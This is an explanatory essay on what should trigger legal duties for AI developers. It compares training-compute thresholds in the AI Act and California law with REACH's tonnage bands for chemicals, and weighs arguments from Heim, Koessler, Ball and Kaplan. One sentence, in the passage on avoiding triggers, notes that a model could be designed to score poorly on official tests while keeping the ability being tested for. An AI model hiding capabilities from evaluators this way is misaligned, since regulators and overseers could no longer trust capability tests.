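# Market volume or development effort: what should trigger legal duties for AI

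## Triggers, proxies, hazard and exposure

A company that makes or imports a chemical in the European Union must give the authorities more safety data as its yearly tonnage rises. A company that develops a large AI model must give them more once the computation used to train it passes a fixed number of operations, and that duty can begin before the model has any users. The measurable fact that starts a legal duty is called a trigger. For chemicals, the trigger is the amount of product that enters circulation, rather than the effort of making it, as for AI. Lawmakers who want safety evidence from AI developers can keep using development effort as the trigger, as most laws on the most advanced models do. They could also use the number of users, either as a replacement or as a second trigger.

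### Three EU laws

The EU's general chemicals law, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), is known as REACH, short for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. A company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, and must provide more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Companies had until 31 May 2018 to register everything above the one-tonne threshold, according to a European Parliament summary.

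The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026. The Act bans some uses of AI, regulates others as high-risk, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct tasks and be built into many products by other companies. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *CHAPTER V*, a guide by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Its strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission can also classify models as having systemic risk using criteria in Annex XIII, which include user numbers.

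The Digital Services Act governs online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces. Platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU face stricter duties, including assessing the systemic risks of their services. A recipient counts as active if they used the service at least once in the month.

### Why laws need triggers

If a legislature ordered a full safety assessment of every product and regulated each one according to the result, the cost would be very large and mostly wasted. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts the vast majority of AI applications in the group with no particular risk, including spam filters, product suggestions and computer games. A law that demanded evidence only from the makers of risky products would be circular, because nobody knows how risky a product is until someone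 has assessed it.

Some industries regulate on estimated risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Engineers can defend such figures when they have long records of how parts fail. AI developers have few such records and must consider a very large number of possible accidents and misuses. The paper therefore recommends that estimates of AI risk inform decisions but not determine them.

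Lawmakers use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Any proxy will subject some harmless products to pointless duties and miss some dangerous ones. Raising the threshold reduces the first error and increases the second.

How much these errors matter depends on what happens when a product crosses the threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a crude proxy should serve only as an initial filter, picking out the few products that deserve a closer look to decide which precautions they need. They cite similar filters in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and investigates further only if it does. EU data protection law requires an impact assessment from organisations that process personal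 data "on a large scale", and left member states to define the scale. They chose different thresholds, most of them based on the number of people whose data an organisation holds.

### Hazard and exposure

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and the AI Act uses the same definition. For comparing triggers, a division that chemical regulators use is more helpful. Hazard is the harm a substance or model is capable of causing. Exposure is how many people or environments come into contact with the hazard, and how intensely. As a rough relation,

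risk ≈ hazard × exposure,

so that a product with almost none of either poses almost no risk, however much it has of the other.

Two substances with invented numbers show how this works. One is highly toxic but stays inside a single sealed plant with 20 workers. Contact would kill half of those exposed, but the seals keep each worker's chance of contact to one in 100,000 a year. The expected toll is 20 × 1/100,000 × 1/2, or one death in 10,000 years. The other substance is a mild irritant in a widely sold detergent. If 50 million people use it and one in 1,000 gets a rash, it causes 50,000 rashes a year. Someone still has to judge how many rashes are as bad as a death. The first estimate also holds only while the seals do. If a tank bursts and the contents drift into a town, exposure rises several thousandfold within hours, although the hazard has not changed.

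REACH treats hazard and exposure separately. A company that registers ten tonnes or more of a substance a year must first assess its hazards to human health and the environment, including whether it persists and builds up in living things, and any hazards from physical and chemical properties such as flammability. The company must go on to estimate exposure, and use hazard and exposure together to characterise the risk, only if the substance meets set hazard criteria. Although tonnage triggers these duties, better evidence about exposure can reduce them. A manufacturer that converts a substance into another one on the same site, a case close to the sealed plant, can register it with existing information and no new tests if it confirms rigorous containment throughout the substance's life. Otherwise, the full requirements apply.

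An AI model's hazard is the damage it could do through misuse or malfunction, for instance by helping a criminal break into computer systems. Its exposure is how many people use it or depend on it, and how heavily. Development effort is mainly evidence about hazard, while the number of users is mainly evidence about exposure. The two overlap somewhat because, as Heim and Koessler observe, people are likely to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more.

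### Four kinds of trigger

Development-input triggers measure what went into making a product. The usual one for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Toner and Fist, who wrote up a 2023 series of expert workshops on how to define advanced AI in law, also list the money and energy used in development.

Capability triggers depend on what a finished model can do. Developers measure this with benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test questions, or with red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities. The AI company Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy ties particular safeguards to particular abilities. The AI Act also uses a capability criterion. It places a model in the systemic-risk tier if the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and training compute above 10^25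 FLOP only creates a presumption that they do.

Market-volume triggers are based on how much of a product companies distribute or how many people use it, such as tonnes under REACH or active recipients under the Digital Services Act. Participants in the workshops that Toner and Fist describe suggested an AI version based on how far a model has become integrated into society.

Company-size triggers depend on the firm rather than the product, and they usually lighten duties. The AI Act has several such measures for small and medium-sized enterprises. In 2026 the European Union set out to extend them, where appropriate, to "small mid-caps", the next size up, partly because a growing firm would otherwise immediately face the rules for large enterprises. A firm's size is weak evidence of hazard or exposure, since a large bank may use no AI riskier than a spam filter, but it is better evidence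 of whether the firm can pay for an assessment.

### Five tests for a trigger

Heim and Koessler compare possible triggers on several features, which reduce to five tests.

A trigger should track the risk at issue, and the same measure may track some risks much better than others. The number of users correlates with the risk of accidents and, to some extent, with the risk of misuse, because a larger user base is more likely to include people with bad intentions. It may not correlate at all with the risk that someone steals a model before its release. A regulator worried about theft could therefore reasonably want a different trigger than a regulator worried about bad medical advice to the public.

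The second test is whether companies and regulators can easily measure the quantity. A developer can calculate training compute from a model's specifications or hardware-use records, and the company that rents out the computers can confirm the figure without seeing how the model works. Capability is harder to measure. Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's results, and testers have difficulty proving that a model lacks an ability, because a better method might reveal it.

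How early the number is known also matters. Developers plan large training runs in detail and can estimate the compute before they start, so a regulator can require protection against theft during the run. Capability tests require a model, and a reliable user count is available only after release. A late number is tolerable when harm builds up gradually, and REACH relies on harm building up this way. A company must immediately tell the Agency what further information it needs when its registered substance reaches the next tonnage threshold, so data requirements grow as the substance spreads. This arrangement would act too late if a single early event could do irreversible damage.

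The fourth test is how easily companies can avoid the trigger. US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so many people and businesses split large transactions into smaller ones. Toner and Fist expect AI developers to be similarly creative in accounting for compute if strict duties depend on it. Heim and Koessler are more confident because, with a given model design and training method, a developer who really uses less compute gets a less capable model. These views are compatible, since creative accounting lowers the reported figure without lowering the risk, while a real cut in compute lowers both and gives a regulator little reason to object. Benchmarks are more vulnerable to harmful avoidance, because a developer can design a model to score poorly on the official test while keeping the ability the test is supposed to detect.

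Finally, a good trigger spares the developers that can least afford to comply. Training compute does this fairly well, because developers that use more of it spend more. At 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. But a fixed threshold spares fewer small developers over time, because the computation a dollar buys on AI chips has been doubling roughly every two years. In REACH, tonnage serves this purpose as well as its main one. The European Union gave two reasons for using it in the preamble: volume indicates the potential for exposure, and a minimum volume means that only companies able to "carry the associated burden" have to assess their substances. Tonnage can serve both purposes because a firm that sells a lot of a chemical usually earns a lot from it. The link between volume and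 income is looser for AI, where a developer can give a model away to millions of people.

Heim and Koessler rated three of the candidates as follows. The second test includes verification by outsiders. The third test has two rows because a number may be available before release but not before training.

| Test | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the risk | Medium | Medium to high | High for some risks, low for others |
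| Easy to measure | High | Medium | High |
| Outsiders can verify it | High | Medium | Medium |
| Known before training | Yes | No | No |
| Known before release | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Hard to avoid | High | Low to medium | High |
| Rises with development cost | High | Medium to high | Medium |

These are Heim and Koessler's first-pass judgements, not findings from data. They still show a conflict between the tests, since compute is easier to measure than capability but tracks risk less closely. Heim and Koessler would resolve it by matching the duty to the trigger, so that a crude proxy triggers only light or provisional duties, and burdensome or final ones require better evidence. On that view, a rough number is enough to make a developer notify a regulator and test its model, but not to keep the model off the market.

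## What tonnage measures under REACH

Tonnage under REACH is the amount of one substance that one company makes in the EU or imports into it each year. A company that does both adds the two amounts together. To calculate its tonnage, a company does not need to know how much of the substance its competitors sell or how many people come into contact with it.

### Counting the tonnes

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) runs the system, and its *Guidance on registration* (2021) sets out how to calculate tonnage. A company totals the amount of a substance for each calendar year across all sites that belong to the same legal entity. If it imports the substance in mixtures such as paints, it multiplies the weight of each mixture by the substance's share of that weight. If it knows the share only as a range, it uses the highest value.

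A substance in finished goods counts only if it is meant to be released in use, like the scent in a scented toy. The full amount in the goods then counts, including any that isn't released. In ECHA's example, a company imports three products, each containing 60 tonnes of a substance a year. The first is not meant to release any, the second releases 40 tonnes in normal use, and the third releases 10. The company has to register 120 tonnes, the full content of the second and third products, although they release only 50 tonnes.

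Tonnage under REACH also includes exports. In the preamble, the European Union extended the rules to substances that companies make in the EU and sell abroad. A plant that exports its entire output therefore has the same tonnage as one that makes the same amount and sells it all within the EU.

### The four tonnage bands

A company may not make or import one tonne or more of a substance a year without registering it. The information required in the registration depends on the tonnage band.

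| Tonnes a year, per company | What the company must submit |
|---|---|
| 1 to under 10 | A first set of data on physical properties, toxicity and environmental effects, with less for some substances that were on the market before REACH |
| 10 to under 100 | The first set, a second set and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to under 1,000 | All of the above, and proposals for further tests, mainly of long-term effects |
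| 1,000 or more | All of the above, and proposals for a last set of tests |

In the top two bands, a company must propose the extra tests to ECHA and wait for its decision before running them, partly because many of the tests use animals. Crossing one or ten tonnes brings a fixed list of requirements, while crossing 100 tonnes starts a discussion between the company and the regulator about what is worth finding out.

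### Why legislators chose volume

Before REACH, the EU already used volume to trigger testing, with a much lower threshold. The European Commission's *White Paper Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the plan that led to REACH, describes the older system. Companies had to test any substance introduced since 1981 once they marketed more than 10 kilograms of it, with further tests at 100 kilograms, one tonne and above. Substances already on the market in 1981 were exempt from these requirements, and they made up more than 99% of the total volume.

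The Commission proposed a single set of rules for old and new substances, starting at one tonne. For new substances, this raised the threshold a hundredfold. The Commission wanted to concentrate testing on the chemicals that mattered most, and it thought the old rules had discouraged companies from developing new and often safer ones. It expected about 30,000 substances to need registration and about 80% of those to need nothing more. Authorities would look closely at roughly 5,000 substances above 100 tonnes, and at lower-volume substances that raised concern.

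The White Paper gives the background to the two reasons in REACH's preamble, potential exposure and ability to pay. On exposure, it cites asbestos, benzene and the pesticide DDT. Authorities banned or restricted them only after they had caused damage, because they came into use in large quantities before anyone knew enough about their effects. A tonnage trigger is supposed to make companies research a substance's effects while its quantity is still growing.

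The White Paper says that income from low-volume sales does not cover extensive testing. It estimates that the basic set of tests, which it proposed to require from 10 tonnes, would cost about €85,000 per substance, and that the further sets at 100 and 1,000 tonnes would cost about €250,000 and €325,000. A company selling 10 tonnes a year would pay €8,500 per tonne of one year's output. A company selling 1,000 tonnes would pay €660 per tonne, even if it had to buy all three sets at once.

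Two years later, the European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) warned that companies selling less than 100 tonnes of a substance might be unable to afford the tests, even if they spread the cost over several years. Some would stop selling the substance, and their customers would have to reformulate their products. The textile industry was a particular worry because it buys many dyes and finishing agents that suppliers make in volumes of 1 to 100 tonnes on thin margins. The Commission therefore cut the requirements for volumes of 1 to 10 tonnes until the total cost per tonne was of the same order as in the next band up.

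Substances that expose more people usually come from companies that can pay for more testing, but a company may also sell small amounts of a substance to a great many consumers. In that case, the European Union mostly gave priority to affordability. It required companies in the lowest tonnage band to produce new toxicity data only for priority substances, citing the possible impact on low-volume substances.

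### Lighter rules for contained uses and research

In 2001 the European Commission acknowledged criticism that the older system took too little account of differences in exposure. It proposed letting companies skip tests where exposure was low. The clearest result is the treatment of intermediates, substances that a company makes to convert into something else.

An intermediate that never leaves its site can be registered without new tests, as in the sealed plant example. Similar rules apply to intermediates transported between sites. The supplier must confirm, or have the customer confirm, that equipment keeps the substance rigorously contained throughout its life cycle, including during cleaning, maintenance and unloading, and that only trained staff handle it. The supplier can then register hundreds of tonnes a year using information it already has. Above 1,000 tonnes a year, it must add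 the first set of data, which an ordinary substance needs at one tonne.

ECHA gives the example of a company that makes 2,300 tonnes of a substance a year and uses 1,700 of them as an intermediate under strict control. The company reports both figures, but only the other 600 tonnes determine how much data it must submit, so it falls in the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes instead of the top one.

Laboratory research normally uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, so it needs no exemption from registration. Pilot production can use much more, but a company may leave those tonnes out of its registration for five years while it develops a product or process, alone or with named customers. It must tell ECHA what the substance is, how much it expects to use and who the customers are. ECHA can require that only the customers' staff handle the substance, that none of it reaches the public and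 that the company collects what is left at the end. The company can ask for up to five more years, or ten for medicines and for substances that it does not put on the market.

This exemption has no fixed tonnage limit, but it applies only while the substance is not yet on sale to "an indefinite number of customers", in the words of the REACH preamble. It can change a company's duties near a threshold. A company that makes 11 tonnes and uses two for such research registers nine, and so avoids the second set of data and the chemical safety report.

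Some deductions are made for reasons other than low exposure. In another of ECHA's examples, a company makes 120 tonnes of magnesium hydroxide, of which 70 go into medicines and 50 into a mixture. It registers only the 50 tonnes because medicines have their own safety legislation, even though patients swallow much of the other 70. A company's registered tonnage can therefore be well below the amount that reaches people, or well above it if the company exports.

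### When sales carry a company into the next band

Suppose a company sells 80 tonnes of a substance one year and 120 the next. When it reaches 100 tonnes, it must notify ECHA, and the notice gives it a chance to find other companies that already hold the data. The company then updates its registration, pays a further fee and proposes the tests for the new band.

The company can keep selling in the meantime unless ECHA objects within three weeks. During that time, ECHA checks only whether the file is complete, not whether the science is good. For a new substance, ECHA then has 180 days to draft a decision on the proposed tests, which can begin only after the final decision. The evidence on long-term effects therefore arrives well after the company reaches 100 tonnes. If sales jump from 80 tonnes to 800 in a year, a lot of the substance will be in circulation by then.

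Companies can also move down a band, and they have a reason to when ECHA is about to demand expensive tests. ECHA's *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation* (2022) announced that the agency would consider such changes until it sent the company its final decision, a change of practice that followed a ruling by its Board of Appeal. A company moving down had to prove how much it had made or imported in the preceding calendar year. Later appeal rulings rejected an approach based only on the calendar year and required an individual assessment, according to the *Guide for compliance with EU REACH Article 22 1 deadlines* (2025) from Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association. A company that stops making the substance altogether when it receives the draft decision loses its registration, and ECHA then normally cannot ask it for more information.

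A company just above a threshold can therefore weigh the cost of the tests against the profit on its last few tonnes. One that sells 1,020 tonnes can leave the top band by selling 21 fewer, which would save it about €325,000 at the 2001 prices. It would lose the profit on those 21 tonnes every year, while the tests are a one-off cost, so the saving is worth most to a company whose sales are not growing.

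### Many small suppliers of one substance

If ten firms each import 0.9 tonnes of the same substance a year, none has to register, though together they import nine tonnes. A single firm importing nine tonnes a year would have to register and supply the first set of data. Consumers, workers and rivers could be exposed to the same amount in both cases.

The same thing happens at the higher thresholds. Ten firms with 90 tonnes each can supply 900 tonnes without proposing any tests of long-term effects, and ten firms with 900 tonnes each can supply 9,000 tonnes without proposing the last set of tests. ECHA adds sites together because they belong to one legal entity, which implies that two subsidiaries of the same group count separately. A corporate group could therefore stay in a lower band by dividing production between them, though it would need a second registration.

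In 2001, the European Commission proposed letting authorities require more tests when the combined volume of all suppliers was considerably above the next threshold for a single supplier. The final law does this less directly. ECHA ranks substances for closer evaluation by hazard, exposure and tonnage, and the tonnage can include the combined figure from several registrations. The national authority that evaluates a substance can then demand information beyond the standard requirements. This can help with the ten firms at 90 tonnes, which are all registered, but not with the ten at 0.9 tonnes, because they have no registrations to add up. For the same reason, their volumes are missing from the total tonnage bands that ECHA (2012) said it would publish for each registered substance.

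The gap is much smaller when one company supplies a large amount of the substance. Companies that register the same substance normally submit their hazard data jointly, each contributing to the data its own tonnage band requires. One company selling 1,000 tonnes can therefore generate the full set of evidence for a substance that nine others sell in small amounts, and the toxicity findings apply to the substance whoever sells it. The gap matters most for speciality chemicals with many small suppliers and no large one.

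### Where the tonnes go

After the deductions for contained intermediates, research and a few other uses, every tonne counts the same. A solvent that circulates inside a closed reactor doesn't get the lighter treatment given to intermediates, because the reaction does not turn it into another substance. A hundred tonnes of it put a company in the same tonnage band as a hundred tonnes of an ingredient in face cream that people use every day.

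REACH allows for the difference at a later stage. From ten tonnes upwards, a company can leave out some tests if evidence on exposure and its safety measures justifies it. The company with the solvent has an incentive to provide that evidence. But REACH does not automatically require more data when a company sells half a tonne of a substance in a popular household product, because that amount is too small to require registration.

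A yearly count also leaves out what remains from earlier years. If a company sells 0.9 tonnes a year of a substance that does not break down, 27 tonnes will have built up after 30 years without the company ever reaching the threshold. REACH partly addresses this by requiring permission to use certain very hazardous substances, whatever their volume. The count also depends on companies declaring their tonnage honestly.

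### How well production volume predicts exposure

The best evidence on whether volume indicates exposure comes from the United States, where the government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects urine samples from a cross-section of the population. *High Throughput Heuristics for Prioritizing Human Exposure to Environmental Chemicals* (Wambaugh et al., 2014) used traces of about a hundred chemicals in these samples to estimate how much of each one people were taking in. It then used regression to find which simple facts about a chemical best predicted that intake.

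Production volume and four facts about use, such as whether a chemical went into consumer products or pesticides, together explained about half of the variation in intake between chemicals. Volume alone therefore explained at most about half, and probably much less, because the facts about use also contributed. Volume can help separate chemicals with very high intakes from those with very low ones, but it is a weak basis for distinguishing between two chemicals in neighbouring tonnage bands.

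Later models did better by adding information about how chemicals reach people. *Consensus Modeling of Median Chemical Intake for the U.S. Population* (Ring et al., 2019) combined 13 exposure models with other predictors and sorted the predictions by four routes: consumer products, food, industrial releases and pesticide releases. The combined model explained about 80% of the variation in intake across 114 chemicals.

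Other work suggests that how a chemical is used matters for exposure. *The CompTox Chemistry Dashboard*, a paper on a public database of the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists three important indicators of how likely exposure is: the kinds of product that contain a chemical, its share of their weight and its function in them. *A Toxicological Framework for the Prioritization of Children's Safe Product Act Data* notes that the agency's exposure predictions correlate with the NHANES measurements, especially for chemicals in consumer products. Hubbard, Ring and colleagues (2022), in *Exposure Prioritization (Ex Priori)*, built a model that ranks exposures to 1,108 chemicals in 228 types of consumer product. They found that they needed to account for differences in people's habits, and used the model to estimate how exposures shifted when those habits changed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

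None of these studies tests REACH directly. The NHANES data cover the general population, so they show little about workers who handle a chemical and nothing about wildlife, both of which REACH is meant to protect. The American studies also used national production volume, whereas a REACH band is based on one company's tonnage. That is likely to be a worse predictor of exposure because it leaves out what other companies supply. The evidence supports using tonnage to decide which substances deserve an initial review, but how people use a substance is better evidence of whether they are exposed to it.

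### Plans to revise REACH

In 2021 the European Commission published options for revising REACH. One was to require a chemical safety assessment from one tonne instead of ten, and another was to end the registration exemption for some polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics. These changes would add to a company's duties at a given tonnage, but those duties would still depend on the company's own yearly tonnage. The Commission planned to make a formal proposal by the end of 2025 but missed that date after its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board objected to the impact assessment.

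## What training compute measures

A company's tonnage under REACH is counted from zero each January and rises as the company produces or imports more. An AI model's training compute depends mainly on the model's size and the amount of text it is trained on, both of which the developer chooses before training. Once training ends, the figure stays the same however many people use the model.

### Estimating the number of operations

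A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. The training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations the computers perform per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the parameter should change given the right answer takes about four more.

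Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 that California uses.

Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those enter the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them per token would need 9.4 × 10^24 operations to train on the same text. That is just under the EU threshold, although the model would have more than twice as many parameters as Meta's.

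A developer can also estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Chips run slower than this in real training, and the research group Epoch AI, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), assumes that they achieve 20% to 60% of their top speed. At 40%, 10,000 A100s would need about 50 weeks to perform as many operations as it took to train Llama 3.1 405B.

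There is no standard method for counting training compute, and the choice of method can matter near a threshold. For example, Nvidia's H100 chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, but a plain count of operations gives both the same weight. Heim and Koessler think such details are not critical while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20% error is equivalent to about seven weeks of growth. An error of that size matters little for the general trend, but it could put a developer's model over a legal threshold when its true compute is 10% below it.

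### Which stages of training count

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Post-training then makes the model more useful, through methods that include fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, software scores the model's answers and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

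Recital 111, in the preamble to the AI Act, counts the compute used for everything a developer does before release to improve the model's capabilities, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by AI models). California counts the compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

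Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, for three reasons. The research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, so there is no empirical basis for including other operations. They also found that fine-tuning used too little compute to matter, usually about 1% of the pre-training total and at most about 14% in any large model they knew of. Finally, developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, and remeasuring every version would be a heavy burden. They acknowledge that post-training can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more compute would, but they would let regulators discover those gains by testing the finished model.

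The argument about size was made before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The argument about burden still holds for customers who make small changes, but a leading developer can easily record how much compute it uses for its own post-training.

The counting rule makes a large difference in distillation, where a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose a model with 20 billion parameters is trained on 5 trillion tokens generated by a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^23 operations. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10^24, because each token requires about two operations per parameter of the larger model. A developer that follows Recital 111 reports the sum of the two, which is under 10^25 but nearly eight times the figure reported by a developer that counts only pre-training. Neither figure includes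 the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model, although much of the small model's ability comes from that training.

A company that makes both models already has one above the EU threshold, but a second company that buys the text and trains the small model may have none.

### Why Heim and Koessler favour compute

Heim and Koessler base their case on six features. Compute tracks risk, is easy to measure, is known early, can be verified by outsiders, is hard to avoid and rises with cost. Most of the argument is about the first, which depends on a chain of three correlations:

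compute → loss → capability → risk.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, a pattern they call a scaling law. In a simple scaling law, loss is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power. If the exponent is −0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, whether the developer starts from 10^23 operations or 10^25. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models are more dangerous when misused, and their failures matter more because people rely on them more.

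None of the three correlations is perfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and an ability can seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler note that more capable models may be safer in one way, since they can be more accurate and harder to trick. They say no data shows whether this outweighs the effect of people relying more on these models.

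The other five features are practical. Compute is a single number and, unlike benchmarks, does not go out of date. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips, so a developer has a strong reason to estimate the total compute accurately in advance. Heim and Koessler's cost figures exclude staff and any computing beyond pre-training, so a developer's total cost is higher.

California's legislature values some of the same features. Under section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code, the state's yearly review of its definitions must favour ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

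Heim and Koessler would still use compute only as a first filter. Beyond notification and testing, they would let it trigger a few precautions, such as protection against theft, as long as the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, because a biased hiring tool or a model that infringes copyright is a problem whatever its size.

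### Objections from Hooker and Ball

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler largely agree that the proxy is poor, and cite Hooker when they call compute a "very crude proxy", but they reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. Lawmakers have mostly used thresholds to decide which developers must report, test and secure their models, and Heim and Koessler think a crude measure is good enough for that. On obsolescence, they expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

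The reply to the first objection is convincing. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because a filter that misses the most capable models fails at its only task. Whether regulators can keep up depends on how fast the link between training compute and capability weakens.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, raised a different objection the same year in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Compute is a cost, and companies try to cut costs even without a legal reason. Ball contrasts this with US banking law, which treats banks differently depending on how much capital they hold. Banks generally want to grow even if growth brings stricter rules, whereas AI developers already want the same results from less compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to look for ways to do that.

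Ball's examples include a Cohere model that beat the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth of the parameters. Sakana AI merged existing open models into one that scored better than any of them. This took very little compute because Sakana did not train a model from scratch. Ball concludes that lawmakers have two bad options. If they keep raising the threshold to match the largest models, they cover only the biggest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon reach the same capabilities without oversight. If they leave the threshold where it is, cheaper computing will eventually bring much of the industry under it.

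Heim and Koessler distinguish deliberately avoiding a compute threshold from falling below it through technical progress. A developer cannot just use less compute and keep the same capability, though better methods make this possible over time. The distinction matters for judging a developer's honesty but does little for a regulator, because an equally capable model falls below the threshold either way.

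A better answer to Ball is that small developers gain less from many new methods, which help large training runs more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's example, which uses made-up numbers, a mixture-of-experts design saves almost no compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Where this is true, better methods widen the lead of the companies with the most compute.

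In practice, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Ball would accept reporting requirements for models trained with the most compute. Heim and Koessler would also require tests and risk assessments, so the two sides mainly disagree about who should have to do those.

### Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. This is some of the best evidence so far on whether compute thresholds are becoming obsolete. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

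Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also says that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 and without slowing its research. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A developer with a large research budget can thus produce a highly capable model whose own training total looks modest.

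If a law with a 10^26 threshold imposes duties model by model, it misses most of a leading developer's releases from 2026. Anthropic may still be subject to such a law, because one model above the threshold can be enough to cover its developer. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the company's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, Anthropic could have duties that apply to the whole company, such as publishing a safety policy, but a duty to report on each model above the threshold would not extend to the models below it.

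Kaplan's statement also does not show that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is too high. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations fits his description and is five times the threshold. Six months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had itself recommended the same threshold, but only for developers with large AI revenues or research budgets. It added that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and that a threshold based on capability might then make sense.

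A lower threshold has critics too. In October 2026, the technology investor David Sacks objected that a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is compatible with Kaplan's figures, because a fixed threshold can miss a growing number of capable models as methods improve and also cover more small companies as computing gets cheaper. Moving the threshold reduces one problem but makes the other worse.

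### Reinforcement learning and the link to capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan objected in a post that this loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table shows figures from his post, as 机器之心 reports them. The capability score is Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks.

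| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is the more capable model.

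This is a problem for Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pre-training compute. Models with the same loss may well have had similar pre-training, in which case their method would treat GPT-4o and o3 alike. The EU and California also count reinforcement learning compute, which captures part of the difference. But simply adding the two assumes that an operation in reinforcement learning adds as much capability as one in pre-training, and Heim and Koessler were right that scaling laws give no basis for that assumption.

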